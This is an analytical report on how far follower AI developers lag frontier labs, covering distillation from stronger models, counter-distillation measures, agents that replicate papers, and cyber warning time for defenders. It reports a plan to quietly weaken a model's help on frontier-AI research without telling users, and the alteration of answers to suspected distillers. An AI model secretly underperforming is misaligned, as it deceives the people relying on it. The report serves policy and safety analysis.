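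A follower can invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the answers of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, a leader with ten times a follower's compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute gives researchers a strong reason to save it, and leaders have more to lose if a risky idea ruins a huge training run. DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed its memory-saving form of attention and its GRPO algorithm. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

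Epoch AI nevertheless expects most important inventions to come from the companies with the most compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. The leading companies also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference after adjusting for prices. Scaling laws, reasoning models and language models based on the Transformer all came from Google or OpenAI. This doesn't prove that compute was the reason, since those companies also employed many of the best researchers.

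Leaders may also gain more than followers from an idea that everyone knows, because they have more compute. A study by Sanderson and colleagues tested techniques at different scales. In a small model, three techniques that help at any size gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson, who worked on the study, puts the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to ideas that need a lot of compute to work well.

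In the earlier example of such an idea, every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by 1.6. If a leader has ten times its follower's compute and both adopt that idea, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to sixteenfold.

The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips, which most independent researchers can't get. This reply applies more to universities than to DeepSeek or Moonshot, which can afford experiments of that size.

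### Copying the leaders' methods

Economists call the benefit that one firm gets from another's research a *spillover*. In AI, knowledge spreads when researchers talk to friends, change jobs or work out a rival's method from public clues.

Learning that something is possible can help followers catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team that tests them one at a time needs five and a half months on average. If a rival's announcement reveals the right direction, the team needs only one month. If the announcement reveals only that one of the ten works, it may still persuade managers to fund the search.

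RoseTTAFold, the University of Washington's copy of AlphaFold 2, shows how much a capable team can achieve with only an outline of a method. The group knew roughly how DeepMind had arranged the network but not its exact design or training method. RoseTTAFold used around half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80 on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2.

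Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before it released its first reasoning model on work other than discovering the method.

Spillovers don't clearly favour followers. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others have moved from universities with little compute to companies with a lot. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders also study the papers and open-weight models that followers publish. Copying can therefore speed up the whole field without narrowing the gap between leaders and followers.

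Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. It doubts an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Market value is a poor measure of technical ability, but Epoch AI has more direct evidence that copying still takes compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

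#### The shortest possible lag

A follower's lag is the time it takes to understand a method, test it, train a model and release it. If training takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, a follower that understood the method completely on the day the leader's model came out and needed no tests would still be at least three months behind. In that time, the frontier would rise by 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

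If the leader had also finished its model six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the technical gap would be nine months. A follower could shorten the wait by hearing about the method before release, for instance from a new employee.

The three-month minimum applies to insights that require a new pre-training run. A company that already has a good base model can apply a new post-training method sooner, which is how DeepSeek could preview a reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. For a small experiment on someone else's open-weight model, the minimum may be only days. Lags can therefore shorten when progress shifts from pre-training to post-training, and lengthen when it shifts back, even if followers' ability to copy stays the same.

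### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the only one of the three routes that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours followers, who get the benefit of an expensive model without paying to develop it. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The table lists each model's size in active parameters, which are the ones it uses for each token.

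| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

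The smallest model kept most of R1's score in easier mathematics but little of its ability on the science questions in GPQA. Those questions have four possible answers, so guessing earns 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above that level, and the smallest model scored 8.8 points above it.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This gap suggests that a narrow benchmark can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Across many benchmarks, the saving appears to be several-fold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

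*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a similar saving. The Apertus project distilled small models from its own larger one, using 1.7 trillion tokens, and found this two to ten times cheaper than the usual way of pre-training small models. Since leaders can also make small models cheaply this way, the only saving specific to followers is avoiding the expense of training the teacher.

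Distillation needs much less data than pre-training. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. That is a lot for the later stages of training, but it is less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens used to pre-train the original Apertus model, so a follower still needs a good base model of its own.

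Training a model on worked reasoning can improve it much more than training on final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on school mathematics problems. Its score rose from 0.8% to 3.4% with only questions and answers, and to between 52% and 55% with reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. On the harder MATH problems, adding the reasoning raised the score by only 1 to 5 points over training on questions and answers alone.

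Imitation also has limits. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train models, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation. Epoch AI therefore expects followers to need their own training environments, even if they distil heavily. It also doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

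Even a several-fold reduction in the compute needed could shorten lags a great deal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 25 months to catch up. If distillation cuts its needs by a further factor of four, the effective gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to 10 months, which is close to the upper end of recent lags for open-weight models. The factor of four is illustrative, and estimates of the yearly fall may already include some of the effect of distillation.

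### Measures against distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) adds that Chinese developers could buy access through resellers for as little as a tenth of the list price.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies say this makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no measurements. Billions of tokens would be enough for a project like DeepSeek's distilled models, but extracting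 them would not show that a company could do without its own research.

Anthropic added new defences against distillation to Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When the model's classifiers detect a likely attempt, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work.

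According to the three agencies, however, Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks of that time, so Moonshot would have had only about 16 days of public access. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that Anthropic had suspended the model because of a US export-control directive.

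If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have added the data late in Kimi K3's training, because there was no time for a new pre-training run. This could also help explain why Kimi K3 did well at web design but poorly in hacking tests. Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Moonshot could not have copied Fable 5's strongest cyber skills through ordinary access.

In September, Martindale (2026) wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks might be simple enough to stop, but that conversation data bought from third parties remained a problem. A genuine customer's conversation looks normal when it takes place, even if the customer later sells it.

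The agencies recommend sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Companies can also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still improved.

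The surest defence is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its extra safeguards, available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for those models. But the public and restricted versions have the same parameters, so restricting Mythos protects only the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. To protect the rest, Anthropic would have to stop selling Fable 5.

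### Secrecy about methods

Companies can also slow followers by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI and DeepMind delayed their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher by months but eventually published them. Companies now often release a model without ever explaining how they built it. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June 2026 models as undisclosed.

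Followers also keep secrets. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba launched its strongest model without revealing its training data or methods. Alibaba later released the weights of one version, along with a description of its layers and other components. Anyone with the weights can work out most of that structure, but not the full training recipe.

Secrecy protects some insights better than others. Anyone who used o1 could see that it thought at length before answering, and OpenAI had said that it trained the model with reinforcement learning, so competitors knew which approach to investigate. But a better way to select training text or adjust parameters may leave no sign in a model's answers. Followers may therefore copy new abilities quickly without knowing how efficiently the leader trains.

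Anthropic made a similar argument to investors in November 2026. In a video that Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown says that discoveries Anthropic calls compute multipliers (another term for compute-equivalent gains) build on each other and are hard for others to replicate.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and lacks one fourfold multiplier, its effective compute is one-fortieth of the leader's. However, a company selling shares has an incentive to describe its advantages as lasting, and Brown gave no figures on how long rivals take to discover the same multipliers.

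Companies have more reason to keep research secret as it becomes more expensive. A company that spends billions on experiments gains little if a competitor can read the results instead of paying for its own experiments. Epoch AI attributes this general point to the economist Kenneth Arrow. It also considers research costs the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

### A growing compute gap

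Data on companies' total compute are scarce, but Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American companies had stayed roughly constant, which could explain the fairly steady gap in capability. The gap in training compute had grown modestly, but training compute is only part of a company's total, and some models use it inefficiently.

Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips. However, Chinese companies can rent computers abroad or buy smuggled chips, and China's own chip industry may catch up later.

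A wider gap in compute would lengthen the lag, but by less if the compute requirement falls quickly. Doubling the gap would put followers a further 7.6 months behind if the requirement falls threefold each year, but only three months if it falls 16-fold. Rapid efficiency gains therefore protect followers from much of the effect of a compute shortage, provided those gains reach them.

### Agents that rebuild published research

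AI agents could shorten the time needed to understand and test a rival's method. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. A language model grades each agent's code and results against a detailed list of requirements. In 2025, the best agent met 21% of the requirements. Doctoral researchers met 41% in 48 hours, though they attempted only some of the papers.

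In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached 33.7% with GLM-5, an open-weight model. Their system divides the work among several agents, which record plans, results and failures in shared files. It scored higher than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which reached 29.5%, and cost about $12 per paper compared with $33. Good organisation can thus partly make up for a weaker model. The comparison with 2025 is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues used a newer model as the grader.

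Scores are far higher on an easier version of PaperBench that grades only the code and doesn't check whether it reproduces the results. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Fable 5. Fable 5's score may include answers from its weaker substitute. These results suggest the best agents can write plausible code for nearly everything in a paper, but a training run can still fail or give the wrong number for reasons a reader of the code would miss.

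*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. It grouped the papers by what their authors had released and ran four agents once on each paper.

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 15% |

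Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their compute allowance, so compute was not the obstacle. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent followed the method properly but got a result too far from the original. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agents, random variation or the papers caused those mismatches.

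A patient human can do much better than the agents tested in RECLAIM, even without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using their code. The comparison is loose because the papers Raff chose were older and he had no fixed compute limit. RECLAIM also excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and the strongest agents would probably have done better.

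More papers may release code than the low figure in *Paper2Code* suggested. RECLAIM's automated check of 687 papers found that 77% had released code. But for frontier models, followers often have neither code nor a paper. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, agents' performance fell rapidly as testers removed more functions from the original code.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a major machine learning conference in 19 days. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Separate teams disagreed about 242 papers. No earlier effort described here attempted nearly as many replications so quickly, but people chose and supervised the work, and confirming one claim is much easier than rebuilding a whole system.

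Agents can already be very reliable on small, well-known problems. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) covers twelve attempts to replicate four papers on using machine learning to solve or discover equations. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agents matched all 158 recorded targets. Three of the papers date from 2016 or 2017, so the models' training data probably included discussions of them or code for them.

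All of these tests require far less than rebuilding a frontier model would. RECLAIM allows at most 96 hours on one chip, or the equivalent, per paper. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used nearly 30,000 times as many chip-hours.

### Will AI researchers help followers or leaders?

Copying seems well suited to AI agents because the goal is known and they can check their work against the original result. Followers also have capable agents, as Qwen's PaperBench score and the results with GLM-5 show. If agents cut the time to understand and test a method from six months to one, but training still takes three months, the lag falls from nine months to four. The leader's finished model would show followers that the effort was worthwhile.

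Agents can also remove practical obstacles to using someone else's method. In the investor video, Brown says moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take months of work by dozens of engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. A follower with a similar model could adapt a published method to whatever chips it had.

But leaders have the best models first and more compute to run them on. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, and that each person produces eight times as much code as before. More code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 rated the model well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. Still, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could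 soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that company data suggest Anthropic's models have sped up coding, debugging and research.

The median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid agent work in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. Over a year of 250 working days, that would cost $150,000, about as much as a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. A company with little compute would struggle to give all its researchers that much help.

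A modest difference in how well companies' AI models do research could widen the gap between leader and follower. Suppose companies' methods become three times as efficient each year without AI help. If AI doubles the leader's research speed, its efficiency grows ninefold a year. If a follower's older model speeds up its research by only 50%, its efficiency grows 5.2-fold. Unless the follower can copy the leader's discoveries, the leader's advantage grows by a factor of 1.7 after a year, which would turn a tenfold gap into a seventeenfold one.

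Leaders can increase this difference by restricting what others do with their models. Fable 5's classifiers also respond to work on frontier language models, such as building systems for pre-training. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It originally planned to weaken the model's help without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers criticized this plan, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would keep the restriction but make the intervention visible.

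Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, argues that this is the wrong way round, and that a company worried about runaway progress should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everybody else use it. He expects this would stop the frontier from advancing and spread power more evenly. Howard's rule would help followers, but it might not stop the frontier, because a follower using the leader's model could overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and the others could use its even stronger model to catch up.

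Agents will probably affect lags differently for published and secret methods. They can already rebuild some published work for tens of dollars, and followers have access to agents good enough to help them. For secret methods, followers have to guess what to build, while a leader can use a better model and more experiments to keep finding new methods. The lag could therefore shrink for ideas that appear in papers or in a model's visible behaviour, but grow for hidden improvements that make training cheaper.

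## How much warning time the lags leave for safety work and governance

Laboratories and safety researchers need to know how long it takes before a published insight leads to a dangerous capability in a frontier model. For everyone else, it matters more how long it then takes before almost anyone can use a similar model.

The time researchers have to prepare for a dangerous capability can be long but hard to use. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Almost 19 months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. If that ability depends largely on reasoning training, as seems likely, researchers had a year and a half to prepare. But nobody in September 2024 could have known that hacking would be the first serious problem, or when it would arrive.

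Clearer signs came much later. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the British government's AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Researchers could have even less time after the next insight. When a method works on models that companies already have, a strong system can follow within weeks, as DeepSeek's first reasoning model did after o1-preview.

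### The sum

For the public, the calculation is a subtraction:

time left = L − N − R

The warning time is L − N, where L is the lag from a frontier capability to its wide availability and N is the time defenders take to notice the capability. If the warning time is shorter than R, the time defenders take to respond, attackers get the capability before the defence is ready.

Epoch AI's latest estimate of L for cyber capabilities, based on benchmark scores, is six to seven months. Suppose N is one month, which gives outside testers time to confirm what a new model can do. For R, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the software industry's usual timetable. Whoever finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days before publishing it. If the developer releases a patch in that time, the finder waits until about 45 days after the patch to publish, so that users can install it. If the patch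 comes just before the deadline, the flaw is published about four and a half months after its discovery.

| Response | Time needed | Left from a 4-month lag | Left from a 6-month lag | Left from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick patch | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| A full disclosure cycle | 4.5 months | −1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Replacing an organisation's old systems (assumed) | 12 months | −9 months | −7 months | −6 months |

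With a lag of six to seven months, defenders can complete a full disclosure cycle only for flaws they find within two to six weeks of noticing the danger. With a lag of four months, the short end of AISI's July estimate, the cycle would end six weeks too late even for a flaw found on the first day.

Defenders also have to repeat this work, because a disclosure cycle takes about as long as AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. By the time they finish with one batch of flaws, frontier models may have improved enough to find another.

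### Seven months from restricted release to download

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before similar models became common.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working way to use it. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was three months ahead.

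The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so part of the rise could come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

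| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to selected partners | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 2 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | 3 |
| 6 October | Anthropic widens access for vetted security teams | 6 |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.5 |
| November | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 7 to 8 |

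The public got access to a model of the same class after only nine weeks, with the classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model as a safeguard. Eighteen days before the launch, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anyone who had counted on a long restriction therefore had to rely on safeguards that were at most a few weeks old.

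A model ahead of trend should give defenders extra time. If open-weight models had stayed six or seven months behind the old trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its release, in May or June 2027.

At first they seemed far behind. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The security company Semgrep found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one kind of website flaw. But SC Media that summer quoted Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, as saying that open-weight models had not caught up with Mythos's most consequential abilities.

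By the autumn, one open-weight model had come much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, about five months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the lag from Mythos Preview to a comparable open-weight model was probably seven to eight months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, which means that followers also made a jump.

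Three simulated networks are a narrow test, and the lag may be longer for other kinds of hacking. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models keep up better on key benchmarks than in varied work as agents.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before publishing the weights. Given AISI's result, either the reduction was small or the original version was even stronger.

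Kimi K3.1 Pro is widely available only in a limited sense. It has about three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so for now only people who can rent suitable machines can run it.

### What defenders finished

Companies with their own security staff fixed many flaws during those months, while volunteer projects fell behind. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code.

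Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which often depend on volunteers. The next table shows its progress on serious flaws as of 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
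| Found to be real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had agreed to receive without prior checking. Several maintainers said they had too little capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it probably understates the time needed, because it leaves out the 455 of 530 reported flaws that had no known patch yet. Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or fewer than four per project. If each took two weeks to patch, a typical project would have finished within two months of receiving its reports.

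Public records suggest that this did not happen. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, which covers all levels of severity. On 2 November it listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents 217 as the number of fixes from the whole programme. That is too low, since Mozilla alone fixed more. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also found 442 public database entries it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and has said the ledger probably misses some patches. Still, maintainers' complaints make it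 likely that open-source fixes really were slow.

The ledger also marks over 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. This is partly good news for defenders, because the flaw still gets fixed, but attackers can also find the same flaws independently.

Anthropic reports the largest total. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scanning added 5,500 by October. Of the combined total, over 33,000 have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But these figures count flaws found, and finding a flaw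 doesn't make users safer until someone fixes it.

VulnCheck thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger, partly because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. The maintainers of curl also rejected 19 of 34 reports that Anthropic published later in the year. These results cast doubt on the quality of some findings, but the low number of attacks is weak evidence of what will happen once models like Mythos are widely available. Attackers had hardly had time to use Kimi K3.1 Pro when VulnCheck counted, and they will probably get more from unpublished flaws.

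Anthropic recognised the bottleneck early. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that support would gradually shift from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Installation may be the slowest step, but nobody seems to have counted how many patches have been installed.

### The pace of law

New laws usually take much longer than seven months. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, almost 20 and 28 months after the release of Mythos Preview. If open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months, they could catch up with three or four successive frontiers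 in that time.

The comparison is only about speed. The postponed duties mainly concern AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and would not have stopped anyone from hacking with a downloaded model.

Governments can act faster when they already have the necessary powers. The US export-control directive behind Fable 5's suspension came within weeks of the model's launch, though it also stopped legitimate users. A law already in place before a capability appears can combine some of this speed with more predictable rules. For instance, it could require extra security as soon as a model passes a certain test. Legislators would then have finished their slow work before the lag began, but officials would still need a test that measures the right danger.

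### Using the interval to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from two opposite trends. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

Policies that aim at the frontier can therefore focus on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Policies against terrorism or crime usually aim at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, which more and more people can afford. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains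 traces of uranium.

Toner concludes that governments should assume a dangerous capability is likely to spread and use the buffer to prepare. For cyber, this could mean teaching operators of power and water systems what to expect, building the newest AI abilities into common defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. Toner offers these as sketches rather than expert recommendations.

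Better forecasting lengthens the buffer because preparation can begin before the capability exists, which in effect makes N negative. If testers had foreseen Mythos Preview's abilities three months ahead, defenders could have had nine or ten months instead of six or seven. Toner suggests trials that measure how much a model helps people carry out dangerous biological work. As an early sign, Toner cites OpenAI's statement about Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

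In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position for different reasons. They argue that controls on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also block beneficial uses. They want adaptation to complement these controls, not replace them.

The main weakness of this approach is that defenders may not use the time. Glasswing was close to an ideal case because Anthropic identified the danger on the first day, paid for much of the search, and gave defenders the best tool first. Even so, many open-source flaws were apparently still unpatched when a comparable model became available for download. Few biological threats would have a fix as quick as a software patch.

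Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if the buffer is too short, or if several dangers arrive within a few years. The argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. Such a system could do harm at the frontier, before anyone had copied it, so the lag before wide availability would offer no protection.

### Lengthening the interval

If defenders need more time, an obvious response is to slow the spread. The best argument is that a single attack with a biological weapon could kill millions of people, so even a few months of delay could justify major sacrifices. Toner supports limited delays for this reason and objects mainly to trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

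Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, but vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. In a 50-task hacking test described by The Hacker News, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every task for ordinary users. It refused 46 at the level meant for defensive work and none at the level for authorised attack testing, where it completed 34. Vetting can therefore separate users quite sharply, as long as users have no comparable model without these controls.

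Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that they already had one. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking tools could be reserved for well-meaning users.

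The later tests suggest that Uren was a few months early. In July, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were still clearly weaker than the best closed models, and no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests until the autumn. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on open sale without safeguards, attackers could have used it in April. The restriction therefore delayed attackers' access to this level of capability by up to seven or eight months. The delay was shorter to the extent that GPT-5.5, which was on sale, could do the same work.

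Governments can also gain time by limiting followers' compute. Gaining four and a half months, enough for one more disclosure cycle, would require a cut of about a third if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, or almost two thirds if it falls 16-fold a year.

A permanent barrier is much harder to maintain. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and regulators control all training runs above that size. If the compute required falls threefold a year, they would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years to keep blocking the same capability. If it falls 16-fold a year, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of what Google used to train the larger of the original Transformers in 2017. The 16-fold rate may well not last five years, but even the slower rate would subject many more developers to the controls.

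The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects to the burden of control. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control was at least partly enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest models, but not for running a model that is already on the internet.

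### Whether leaders meet each danger first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leaders could have time to prepare even as capabilities become cheaper. Better efficiency has an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets every developer reach a higher level with the same budget.

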